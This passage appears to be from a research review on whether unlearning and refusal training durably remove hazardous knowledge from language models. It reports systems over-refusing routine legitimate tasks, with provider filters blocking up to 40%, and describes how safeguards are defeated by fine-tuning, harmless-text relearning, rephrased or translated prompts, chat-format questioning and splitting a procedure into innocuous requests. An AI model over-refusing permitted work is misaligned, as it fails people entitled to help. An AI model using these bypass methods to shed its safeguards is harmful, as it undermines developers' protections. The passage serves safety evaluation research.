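If a cybersecurity score falls by much more than the forget set can account for, the method must have affected knowledge or skills outside those texts. Hu and colleagues' method, which targets the content of the forget set, lowered the score by only 3 to 5 points, while RMU lowers it much further. They attribute RMU's larger effect to a general disruption of the model's reasoning about the domain. This explanation favors their method, which did poorly on this test, but it is consistent with the biology scores above. It would also explain wrong answers to questions that require the model to work out what a program does, since forgetting documents should not remove that ability.

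Broad disruption isn't necessarily a failure. Li and colleagues wanted methods that generalise from a limited sample of text to a whole hazardous subject, so they assumed that the developer would not have the test questions. However, a score that falls because of disruption is weak evidence that the hazardous knowledge was removed, and the model may also have lost harmless skills.

Some of the test is itself harmless. The researchers behind *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) had people rate 128 of the cybersecurity questions, and judged that 20 tested nothing dangerous, such as how to compress a file. Their model originally scored 58%. If unlearning reduced it to guessing on the 108 dangerous questions and left the other 20 alone, it would score

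(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 0.58) / 128 ≈ 30%

They therefore aim for about 30% rather than 25%. A method that goes lower has probably removed some ordinary computing knowledge too.

Other studies have the opposite problem of too much overlap between the forget set and the test. *EvoMU* (2026) describes experiments that use the WMDP biology questions themselves as the forget set. A low score then shows that the model has stopped answering those questions correctly, but gives little evidence about its knowledge of the rest of the subject. The study also counts lower accuracy as better forgetting however low it falls, so a model that scored 10% would rank above one that scored 25%, the score expected from guessing. But a model can score far below chance only if it recognises many of the right answers and avoids them.

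A model can also score low because it is broken. *RA²* (2026) had several unlearned models write out answers to general-knowledge questions. Models trained with two common unlearning methods produced empty, very short or repetitive text throughout. Such a model can still get a score on a test that scores only answer letters, where its failure would look like successful forgetting.

### Tests closer to a procedure

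Tests that use laboratory protocol questions, troubleshooting tasks, long written answers or cyber exercises come closer to measuring procedural knowledge. No published study appears to have used any of them to compare a model before and after unlearning.

Protocol questions test whether a model can find what is wrong with a set of laboratory instructions. The best known are in ProtocolQA, part of the LAB-Bench set of biology tests. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that the question writers took published protocols and changed or left out a step. The model reads about the poor result of following the altered protocol and chooses the correction from several options. The version in OpenAI's model card removes the options, so the model has to propose the correction itself.

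Two newer benchmarks set harder tasks: repairing and adapting protocols. *LabCompiler* (2026) gives a system a faulty protocol and requires it to find and repair the errors without damaging the correct parts. Some errors are artificial, such as a missing step or two distant steps that no longer agree, and others are real mistakes by student teams. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar and Singhal, 2026) contains 149 cases in which scientists had adapted a published protocol to a new experiment. A good adaptation has to fit both the earlier choices and the later steps, and a weighted list of criteria determines the score. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. The tasks in both benchmarks come from ordinary laboratory work, so researchers can use them without the risk of teaching anything dangerous.

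Troubleshooting tests focus on the part of a procedure that people usually learn by doing it. The Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety, cover practical laboratory problems. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), several options in a virology question may be right, and the model has to select them all. This makes guessing much harder. With five options, for example, there are 31 possible selections, so a blind guess would succeed about 3% of the time.

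A high score on such a test doesn't show that a model's advice would work in practice. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the virology test doesn't measure whether a model is willing to help, whether an experiment would succeed, or how much a user would benefit. Troubleshooting scores would still be especially informative for an unlearned model, because second tries mattered so much in the ten-step example.

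Long written answers are the most direct test of whether a model can produce a plan, because the model has to select the content, put it in order and keep it consistent over several pages. These exercises can be much longer than multiple-choice tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of how much AI helps beginners, allowed 13 hours for one in virology and an hour and a half for each of several multiple-choice tests. The main difficulty is grading, because a plan can be right in many ways. Experts have to read each answer or write detailed criteria for someone else to apply. Grading by a language model is cheaper, but *Answer Matching* found that it agrees poorly with human judgement unless the grader has a reference answer. Refusal also complicates the result, since a model that declines gets no marks even if it has the knowledge.

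In a cyber exercise, the model carries out the task itself. The organisers typically hide a short piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable practice system, and the model succeeds if it breaks in and retrieves the text. Longer exercises use a simulated network and record how far the model gets. The model can try another command when one fails, so the score reflects planning and error correction as well as knowledge. Grading doesn't require an expert. But the exercises are narrow, and Li and colleagues point out that testing a few specific routes to harm can't show that a model is safe across all the others, which is the best argument for keeping a broad knowledge test alongside such exercises.

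Results on unlearned models are probably lacking because researchers often study unlearning on small models, which take little compute to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters, were not trained as chat assistants, and scored only just above 50% on WMDP's biology questions. A model that can't repair a faulty protocol before unlearning can't show any loss afterwards. Stronger open-weight models avoid this problem, and the subject need not be dangerous. Li and colleagues also published forget sets for economics, law and physics so that others could study unlearning on harmless knowledge. Researchers could likewise build a forget set from a family of ordinary laboratory protocols, apply unlearning, and test whether the model can still adapt and repair them.

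## How persistence is measured under fine-tuning and adversarial prompting

A low WMDP score shows how a model answers when nobody is trying to undo its safeguard. To measure durability, researchers try to undo the safeguard by fine-tuning the model or changing the prompts, then test the model again. The result depends on several scores, and how a study combines them can make the same safeguard look strong or weak.

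### The order of a durability test

A complete test has five parts:

1. **Baseline.** The tester scores the original model on a test of hazardous knowledge, such as WMDP, and on a test of general ability, such as MMLU.
2. **Score after the safeguard.** The tester repeats both tests on the protected model.
3. **Pressure.** The tester fine-tunes the model by a stated amount, or changes the prompts in a stated way.
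4. **Score afterwards.** The tester repeats the test of hazardous knowledge.
5. **General ability.** The tester checks that the model can still do other things.

The last check is whether a low hazardous score after fine-tuning means that the safeguard held or that the fine-tuning ruined the model. An adversary who ruins one copy can start again with another, so a ruined model is not evidence of durability. Qi and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in some runs where a defence they examined appeared to hold.

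The safeguard itself can also damage a model, and a single general score may not reveal the damage. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) selected unlearned models that still scored above 50% on MMLU and passably on a test of conversation. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing each next piece of text from eight equally likely candidates. One model's perplexity rose from 7.9 to about 2 billion, far higher than random guessing from its whole vocabulary would give.

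The general-ability check doesn't rule out that fine-tuning taught the model something new. If a tester fine-tunes a model on clock repair manuals and its clock repair score rises, the model may have recovered old knowledge or learned the subject again. To find out which, the tester has to either compare it with a model that never knew the subject or fine-tune on text that doesn't contain the answers.

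### Two ways to report what came back

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model scores 64% on a four-option test before unlearning, 28% after it and 58% after fine-tuning. One summary is the share of the lost score that returned:

recovery = (relearned − unlearned) / (original − unlearned) = (58 − 28) / (64 − 28) ≈ 83%

Other studies divide the final score by the original one:

plain ratio = relearned / original = 58 / 64 ≈ 91%

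The plain ratio is higher because it includes the 28% that the model scored before fine-tuning, most of which it could have got by guessing. Without fine-tuning, recovery would be zero, but the plain ratio would already be 44%. A reader who saw that figure without a definition might think almost half of the knowledge had come back. Reports therefore have to state which formula they use, and it helps if they also give the three scores.

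Recovery can also be misleading. If unlearning lowers the score only from 64% to 60%, a two-point rise counts as 50% recovery, although it could easily be due to chance. If unlearning lowers the score from 64% to 10%, a rise to 25% counts as 28% recovery, although the model is still doing no better than guessing.

### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that distinguishes recovered knowledge from new learning. They apply unlearning to a set of facts and split them at random into two groups, T and V, then fine-tune the model on T and test it only on V.

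The method requires facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. If fine-tuning on some of these facts (T) raises accuracy on the others (V), the information about V must already have been in the weights.

The design therefore distinguishes suppression from removal. A method that suppresses knowledge may give the model a general tendency to answer such questions badly. Training on T can undo that tendency, and the facts in V then reappear. If the method had removed the facts, undoing the tendency would not bring them back.

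Deeb and Roger also give removal an exact definition. Let Y be the answer to a question that is practically impossible to guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let θ be the model's weights and U the unlearning process. The process has removed the answer if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that the unlearned weights reveal about Y. In words, if the true answer had been 1949 and not 1948, the weights after unlearning would not differ in any predictable way. Nobody can measure this quantity directly in a large model, but high accuracy on V shows that it isn't zero.

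Most of the experiments used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, with 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The facts came from history, MMLU and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Deeb and Roger tried three unlearning methods, at strengths that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. After fine-tuning on T, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on V.

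That 88% is a plain ratio, and the original model it was compared with had received the same fine-tuning on T. With the invented scores above, a plain ratio of 88% would correspond to a recovery of 79%. On either measure, the methods had mostly suppressed the facts rather than removed them.

Two controls make the result more convincing. First, Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years, took a model that had never seen them, and trained it on T. It reached at most 31.2% on V, against 25% for guessing, so T taught it little or nothing about V. Second, they built a model in which they knew the birth years were still present. They taught it the years by training its earlier layers, then suppressed some of the years by changing only its later layers. Accuracy on the suppressed years fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on T brought it back to 83%, so the test can detect hidden knowledge.

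When a model had learned the invented people's birth years through fine-tuning rather than pretraining, two of the three unlearning methods kept accuracy on V below 35%, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes to a model, which are easier to reverse. Many unlearning studies teach a model facts about fictional people and then try to remove those facts, so they may overstate how well the same methods would work on hazardous knowledge from pretraining.

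The design could also miss information that is still in the model. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on T might fail to bring back V. A more important limit for procedures is that the design works only with independent facts. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability they couldn't test this way, because learning part of a skill helps with the rest. The steps of a clock repair are connected in the same way. A tester could perhaps avoid this problem by inventing clocks whose screws come out in an arbitrary order, but that would test memory for sequences more than the ability to notice and correct mistakes.

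### When a second test changes the verdict

Running even a well-designed test only once can give an unreliable result. Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences whose developers had reported strong results. RepNoise scrambles a model's representations of harmful questions and answers to stop later fine-tuning from making the model comply. TAR is an unlearning method designed to withstand fine-tuning.

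Qi and colleagues began with the developers' own code and released models. The RepNoise code presented the training examples in a fixed order, which removed chance from the result. They shuffled the examples and ran each experiment five times with different random seeds, which set the order and other chance elements of training. In some conditions, the most harmful of the five results was almost as bad as the result for an undefended model.

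The change was just as large for TAR. The protected model scored about 25% on WMDP's biology questions before any fine-tuning. In the developers' report, two types of fine-tuning run left the score near that level and a third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each type five times, the highest score was above 60% for all three, close to the original model's score. The developers' numbers fell within the range of these repeats, so their results were real but happened to favour their defence.

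An adversary needs only one success. If each attempt has an invented 20% chance of working, and the attempts are independent, five attempts give

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

A defence that stops four out of five attempts may look strong in a single test but still fail against someone who keeps trying for a few hours.

Qi and colleagues also replaced the developers' fine-tuning programs with a widely used public one, and their attacks then succeeded more consistently against both defences. They got past the defence in an earlier TAR model without fine-tuning. The model scored about 25% in the standard WMDP format, but above 45% when they asked the same questions in an ordinary chat format and graded the full written answers. A later version of TAR fixed this weakness but responded poorly to harmless biology questions. It also lost ability on a wider range of tasks than the developers had tested, and it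 complied with some harmful requests that the original model would have refused.

Averaging results across tests can hide such failures, because an adversary can pick whichever method works. TAR's developers tested it against 28 "adversaries" and reported the average score. For biology, 20 of the 28 were versions of the same fine-tuning approach on the same dataset. Suppose 27 attempts leave a model scoring 25% and one restores it to 64%. The average is 26%, although the safeguard has failed completely.

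*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a March 2026 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that developers often claim their defences withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams test these defences, the best hold for only several hundred steps, and ordinary unlearning methods fail within dozens of steps. Models with longer-lasting defences usually lose much of their general knowledge and fluency.

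These figures are in different units, so the gap is smaller than it looks. A step is one update to the weights, usually computed from a batch of examples. With a hypothetical batch size of 20, 300 steps would use 6,000 examples, within the range that developers report. TAR allows a fairer comparison because both figures are in steps. Its developers claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps, but Qi and colleagues largely restored its score in runs of 1,000.

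Outside testing matters because developers tend to design a defence and its tests together, and they have little reason to keep testing once the defence passes. Companies seldom publish results for either kind of test. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They also found no framework that covers the full range of tampering, although toolkits such as TamperBench have begun to standardise testing. Most studies consider only fine-tuning, but an adversary with the weights could also delete parts of a model or merge it with another.

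### Changing the questions and leaving the weights alone

Prompt-based tests take less compute than fine-tuning and also work on closed models. The tester asks for the same knowledge in another way and checks whether the score rises. Because the weights don't change, any correct answer must come from knowledge already in the model, the prompt, or a lucky guess.

The prompt is a serious source of error in these tests. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that replacing ordinary words with numerical inputs tuned by an algorithm can make a model produce any information, so a tester could "recover" a fact that the model never knew. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) proposes "minimal information injection", the principle that a test should add as little new information to the model as possible.

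Doshi and Cooper Stickland applied two unlearning methods to two open-weight models, then rephrased the test questions, translated them, or placed five answered questions from another subject before them. They report increases in accuracy of up to 1,750%. The largest increase was from 1.0% to 17.8% on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which is still below the 25% expected from guessing.

The model scored so low because it seldom gave a usable answer, and a missing answer counted as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 51.4% of the time before the change and 46.8% afterwards, compared with 46.6% for the original model on all the questions. These figures imply that the change raised the share of questions it answered from about 2% to about 38%. This increase, at about the original model's accuracy, is decent evidence of suppression, although the model may have answered mainly the easier questions.

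Doshi and Cooper Stickland tested 12 combinations of model, method and subject. Even with the most effective change of prompt, accuracy passed 30% in only three. When they fine-tuned the models on general web text, every combination returned to more than 92% of its original accuracy. A safeguard can therefore resist new prompts fairly well and still be easy to remove for someone who has the weights.

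A tester can also keep the question and change only the scoring. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that had unlearned the material behind WMDP's cybersecurity questions. They compared the probabilities of the answers themselves rather than those of the answer letters, as in O'Brien and colleagues' fill-in test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, reports that 14 of 23 unlearned models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This count may be a little high because some right answers are easy to spot without the relevant knowledge. Shone and Dunlap also looked at individual neurons, the simple processing units inside the models, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appear to hide knowledge rather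 than remove it.

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, published in August 2026, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues ran a larger prompt-based stress test. Microsoft Research publicised it on 30 November in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026). The researchers taught a 3-billion-parameter model about 200 fictional authors and compared six ways of making it forget some of them. They then tested the four methods that change the model itself, using eight styles of prompt to try to extract 40 answers about two forgotten authors. A second model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

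After unlearning, 72.8% to 84.3% of responses still leaked the targeted information, depending on the method, compared with 87.5% without unlearning. Three of the methods had scored above 0.91 out of 1 on the standard measure of forgetting, which statistically compares the model with one that never saw the forgotten authors. Even fairly direct questions produced leaks 77.5% to 82.5% of the time, so elaborate prompts can't explain most of the gap between these scores and the leak rates. The standard measure is evidently a poor predictor of whether a model will give the answer when asked. Multiple-choice prompts produced the fewest leaks, at 45% to 70%, which also suggests that a test like WMDP may not reveal everything a model knows.

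The exact percentages are less reliable. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the scoring model on seven. In two of the other three, the model being tested made up a wrong answer and the scoring model counted it as a leak. Gupta and colleagues also didn't run the prompts on a model that had never learned about the authors. Such a model would sometimes guess an author's gender or produce a plausible description of their writing style, and some of this would count as recovered knowledge under the low threshold.

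Gupta and colleagues also translated the questions into seven languages and found leaks in only 2.95% of responses. This low rate is weak evidence that unlearning carries over between languages, because the translated test used a different measure, based on the words a response shares with the correct answer. If the model replied in Arabic and the correct answer was in English, the measure would miss a leak. They also give no translated score for the model before unlearning, so it's hard to tell how much of the low rate the unlearning caused.

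Adversarial prompting can reveal that a safeguard fails, but a safeguard that withstands every prompt tested may still fail on another. Shankar and colleagues note that common unlearning benchmarks use fixed questions, whereas a real adversary can learn how the safeguard works and adapt.

### Recovery from harmless text

Fine-tuning a model on harmless text, like Deeb and Roger's design, tests whether hazardous knowledge has been removed and avoids teaching the model the answers. If the knowledge is gone, fine-tuning on unrelated text shouldn't bring it back, but several teams have found that it does. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) recovered most of the supposedly unlearned abilities by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Qi and colleagues largely undid RepNoise with 100 harmless examples, and TAR with text that TAR's developers had chosen as material the model should retain.

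*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in earlier evidence about why training on harmless text restores forgotten knowledge. In an earlier benchmark, BLUR, text closer to the forgotten topic appeared to restore more of it, which supported the idea that similarity to the topic causes the recovery. But the collections of text differed in size, and BLUR went through each a fixed number of times, so the larger ones gave the model more training. The score also rose and fell during training, so the result depended on when the tester stopped.

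Yoon, Hong and colleagues used the same number of fine-tuning steps for every collection of text and recorded the highest score reached during training. Under these conditions, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In a test on the Harry Potter books, meaningless filler text restored about as much knowledge as text about Harry Potter did.

They then tested whether the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. They made a model forget ten fictional authors and tried to recover the authors' full names using two kinds of harmless training text. One asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, but of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they counted the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one into the other:

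similarity = 1 − (changes needed) / (length of the longer sentence)

The questions about other authors' names, which were similar in form to the forgotten questions, had an average similarity to them of 0.45. The other questions about the same authors, which shared the topic, averaged 0.23. With all three unlearning methods tested, the questions with the similar form restored more of the forgotten names. In one case they restored names after a few steps, while the questions on the same topic restored none.

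An answer such as "The author's full name is..." contains a standard phrase followed by the name. Yoon, Hong and colleagues measured how improbable each part had become and found that unlearning had suppressed the phrase more than the name. This seems to be why the name returned when fine-tuning on sentences with the same form made the phrase probable again. When they rewrote the questions to be forgotten in many different forms before unlearning, unlearning suppressed the two parts more evenly. After 50 unlearning steps on the rewritten questions, no names returned.

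This explanation fits their data well, partly because the questions about fictional authors follow rigid patterns. The model had also learned these questions through fine-tuning, which Deeb and Roger found can make unlearning look more robust than it is. Scientific papers and computer code vary much more in form, so sentence form may explain less of the recovery there. The finding still matters for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service, because screening customers' data only for dangerous topics could miss text that weakens a safeguard.

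### Steps, tokens, money and expert hours

Durability results come in several units, and each leaves out something that matters to an adversary.

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | Updates to the weights | The amount of text in each update and the size of the model |
| Tokens | Words or parts of words in the training text | The size of the model and the difficulty of finding suitable text |
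| Money | The price of computing, and sometimes of data | Changes in prices and, often, the cost of failed attempts |
| Expert hours | The skilled work of finding a method that succeeds | Differences between experts, and the saving once somebody shares the method |

Steps are the easiest to report and the hardest to compare between studies. Converting them to tokens requires two more numbers:

tokens = steps × examples per step × tokens per example

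A hypothetical fine-tuning run of 500 steps, with 20 examples per step and 400 tokens per example, uses 4 million tokens in total. Two studies that report only "500 steps" could therefore involve very different amounts of training.

Policymakers can interpret the dollar cost of an attack more easily than the number of fine-tuning steps it takes. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They are unsure whether having to obtain suitable training data would hinder an adversary much.

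Expert hours are the measure closest to the ratings of burglary-resistant safes, and they include the trial and error that a count of steps leaves out. Suppose, for example, that each fine-tuning run costs $20, and that an expert needs 30 runs and 40 hours of work at $100 an hour to find one that succeeds. The total is $4,600, only $600 of it for computing, but anyone who then copies the method pays just $20. A study that reports only the final run would therefore omit nearly all of the first adversary's cost, and one that reports only the total would greatly overstate the cost to anyone who copies the method.

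Deeb and Roger note that the number of training steps needed to restore a score has no clear meaning without a baseline, such as the number needed to teach the subject to a similar model that never knew it.

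## Refusal training and how well it lasts

Refusal training is the first safeguard most developers rely on. On open-weight models, further training undoes it with little loss of general ability. On closed models, experts have taken from ten minutes to more than seven hours to bypass it and the surrounding filters. What the training rewards helps explain both results.

### What each kind of training rewards

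The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, makes written example answers more probable. For an example answer a made of n pieces of text, training lowers the quantity

loss = −[log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ)]

where each probability takes into account the request and the earlier pieces of the answer. If the example answer to a harmful request is a polite refusal, the loss falls as the words of that refusal become more probable. The formula doesn't depend on what else the model could have written, so a model that has the knowledge and declines scores just as well as one that never had it.

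Preference comparisons use pairs of answers to the same request. People choose the better answer in each pair, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to give a score r to any answer so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If a refusal scores 2 points more than a helpful answer to the same harmful request (an invented figure), the formula predicts that people will prefer the refusal 88% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

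objective = average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The penalty, whose strength is β, stops the model from drifting into odd text that happens to get a high score from the reward model. It also favours the smallest change that achieves the reward. A popular variant, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

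Models that reason in writing before they answer can also learn from a written policy. In *Deliberative Alignment* (2024), Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on examples in which the reasoning discusses the relevant rules. They then trained it on further requests, with another model that had access to the policy grading its answers. Because this training rewards following the rules, it should carry over better to requests unlike any of the examples.

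A policy can also require something subtler than a flat refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mostly reports "safe completion", a measure that counts any response the policy allows, including a helpful answer to the harmless part of a request. OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter boundary that the company can switch on for accounts that look risky.

Developers usually combine these methods, and a model can satisfy all of them without losing any knowledge.

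### Why the change is often shallow

Much of the change that refusal training makes affects the first few words of an answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) compared how models predicted each successive token of an answer to a harmful request before and after safety training. The differences were largest at the start and much smaller further on. They also found that base models, which have had no refusal training, produced far less harmful text if their answers began with a standard refusal phrase. Base models have already learned from ordinary writing that a text that opens with an apology seldom goes on to give instructions, so refusal training can achieve most of its goal by making the apology likely.

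Refusal also seems to depend on very little of a model's internal processing. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction, meaning a pattern of activity across many units that can be strongly or weakly present, largely governs whether a model refuses. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on this work by comparing base models with their post-trained versions. The refusal direction had changed considerably, while the direction that separates true statements from false ones had hardly moved. If so little of the processing governs refusal, a model can lose its refusals and keep nearly everything else.

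The same study located stored facts with causal tracing. The researchers gave a model a true statement, such as one that places Paris in France, and a false one that places Seattle there. They then ran the false statement again, replacing the representation at one layer and one word with its counterpart from the true statement. If this moved the model's verdict towards "true", that location helped to supply the fact. Repeating this at every location maps where the knowledge is stored.

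For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the maps before and after full post-training had correlations of at least 0.98 (1 is a perfect match) on all seven sets of statements. Representations from the base model also nearly always worked when Du and colleagues copied them into the post-trained model, which suggests that the old knowledge stays usable. Copying in the other direction often failed, so post-training had also added new ways of representing facts.

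The statements were simple ones about cities, the sizes of numbers and the meanings of Spanish words. None was hazardous or described a procedure. It would be surprising if refusal training removed procedural knowledge and left knowledge of simple facts in place, but these experiments don't rule it out.

Work on toxic language supports the same conclusion. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2024) in which preference training made a model less abusive but left the internal features that promote abusive text almost unchanged. The model had learned small adjustments that bypassed those features.

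Refusal training is often shallow, but better training can make it less so. Qi, Panda and colleagues made models more resistant to several kinds of adversarial prompting by training them on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. OpenAI reports a much larger change between two of its models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts about high-risk biology, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI chose prompts designed to defeat earlier models. However, half of the prompts came from an automated attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, so Astra had not simply memorised the attacks. These tests don't change the models' weights, so they don't show how Astra's refusals would survive further training.

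### What happens when somebody changes the weights

In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Most of the nine represent an adversary, and some represent an ordinary user with innocent aims. For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers tried about 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that left the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, within 10% of the original. The limit is relative, so a model that originally scored 50% had to score at least 45%.

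Without the limit, the search for the most harmful result can select a broken model, which may agree to every request but be of little use. When the researchers removed the limit, one model's MMLU-Pro score fell from 59% to 18%.

The harmfulness score comes from an existing test called StrongREJECT. A grader reads each answer to a harmful request and judges whether the model complied, how specific the answer is and how convincing it sounds. In the version of the test that uses a written rubric, the score is

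score = (1 − refused) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 could mean that a model refused a quarter of the requests and answered the rest perfectly, or that it answered all of them fairly well.

For each of the 21 models, at least one kind of tampering produced a score above 0.74. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. The largest of the 21 had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the best open-weight models of 2026, although the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* calls the tested models leading. Hossain and colleagues also ran a smaller set of tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, which reached 0.88 and 0.93, so size offered no protection in that range.

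Five of the 21 models were versions of one Llama model to which other teams had added defences against tampering. TAR, whose earlier claims Qi, Wei and colleagues had re-examined, gave the best result, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12. But even before tampering, the TAR model scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from failing to use the requested answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Part of TAR's apparent safety may therefore come from a general loss of ability, which also makes harmful answers less specific and less convincing.

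Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences to three models, and none withstood the full set of tests. Some did better under milder conditions, with at most 64 training steps and data that was almost all harmless. One defence, which the researchers had tuned for these conditions, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such a defence may be useful to a company that offers fine-tuning as a service, because the company can limit the amount of training and the data a customer uses.

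A model can score high after tampering without having lost much protection. Some of the 21 were base models, and one of these, from Mistral, scored 0.31 before tampering, probably because it followed instructions poorly. Mistral's post-trained version started at 0.64, so it had little protection to lose. The score also combines willingness to answer with the quality of the answer. After tampering, the post-trained Llama models refused about as often as their base versions but scored slightly higher, apparently because they wrote better answers. An answer can also be specific and convincing but wrong. TamperBench shows that refusals don't last on these models, but it doesn't establish how much real help the models could then give.

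### Refusals that weaken by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when nobody intends harm. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness scores, with little effect on general ability. For the undefended 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average score was 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning and 0.85 after malicious fine-tuning.

The training objective may explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. When a hospital fine-tunes a model on radiology reports, every example rewards doing what the request asks rather than declining. If the earlier refusal training mainly made certain opening words likely, a small general shift towards answering can be enough to displace them. A company that adapts a model therefore needs to test the model's refusals again, even if the fine-tuning data contains nothing objectionable.

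Defences may be more useful against accidents than against adversaries. After harmless fine-tuning, one of the five defended models averaged 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Under malicious tampering, its worst score was 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model.

### Requests that look legitimate one at a time

A model refuses or answers each request as it arrives, but a user can spread a procedure over many requests. Suppose a developer wants a model to refuse to help anyone restore a clock. The model can easily refuse a request for full instructions, but a user could also ask how springs store energy, which oil suits a small pivot and why a tick might sound uneven. Physics students and watch owners ask the same questions, so refusing every question would fail those people, while answering them all would give away much of the procedure.

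OpenAI's account of how people might misuse Astra includes combining steps that are each permissible, across several sessions, accounts and tools, into a harmful whole. In cybersecurity, even the individual steps can be hard to judge. Anthropic notes that professional security testers do many of the same things as attackers, and that the difference is who is doing the work and what authorisation they have. A model can seldom establish either from the text of a request.

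Astra's refusals depend heavily on who is using it. OpenAI reports that the standard version completed 2.4% of a set of tasks that involve building a demonstration of a security flaw, while the version for vetted organisations completed 92%. The standard version evidently had the ability but refused to use it. Defenders build these demonstrations to find out whether a flaw matters, so the refusals somewhat hindered those who hadn't been vetted.

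Long tasks also make small refusal rates matter more. Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, point out that one refusal can make a whole chain of work fail. If a system wrongly refuses 5% of the steps in legitimate work, and the refusals are independent, a task of 20 steps runs without interruption only about a third of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The same arithmetic can help a defender. If the system refuses each step of a harmful task 20% of the time, an adversary gets through 20 steps without a refusal only about 1% of the time. These percentages are invented, and this second calculation is less realistic than the first because an adversary can try again after a refusal and may need help with only a few steps.

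### Over-refusal and provider filters

BioSecBench-Refusal, published in July 2026, measures both kinds of error on longer tasks. It has 61 routine tasks, which its 14 expert writers adapted from published research, and 46 fictional tasks whose hazard becomes clear only when the model analyses the attached data. One of the routine tasks involves designing molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom research.

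Wintermute and colleagues tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on tasks with a concealed hazard. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91), which would be expected if the systems were reacting to alarming vocabulary in both sets of tasks.

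Most of the refusals came from the provider's filter, a separate program that can block a request before the model begins to reason. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks and the model declined another 4%. When asked only to judge whether each task was acceptable, GPT-5.5 and Grok identified between 14.5% and 19.6% of the concealed hazards, compared with 13% when they received the tasks as ordinary requests. The improvement is small, and it is based on few cases because the filters blocked so many tasks before the models could consider them.

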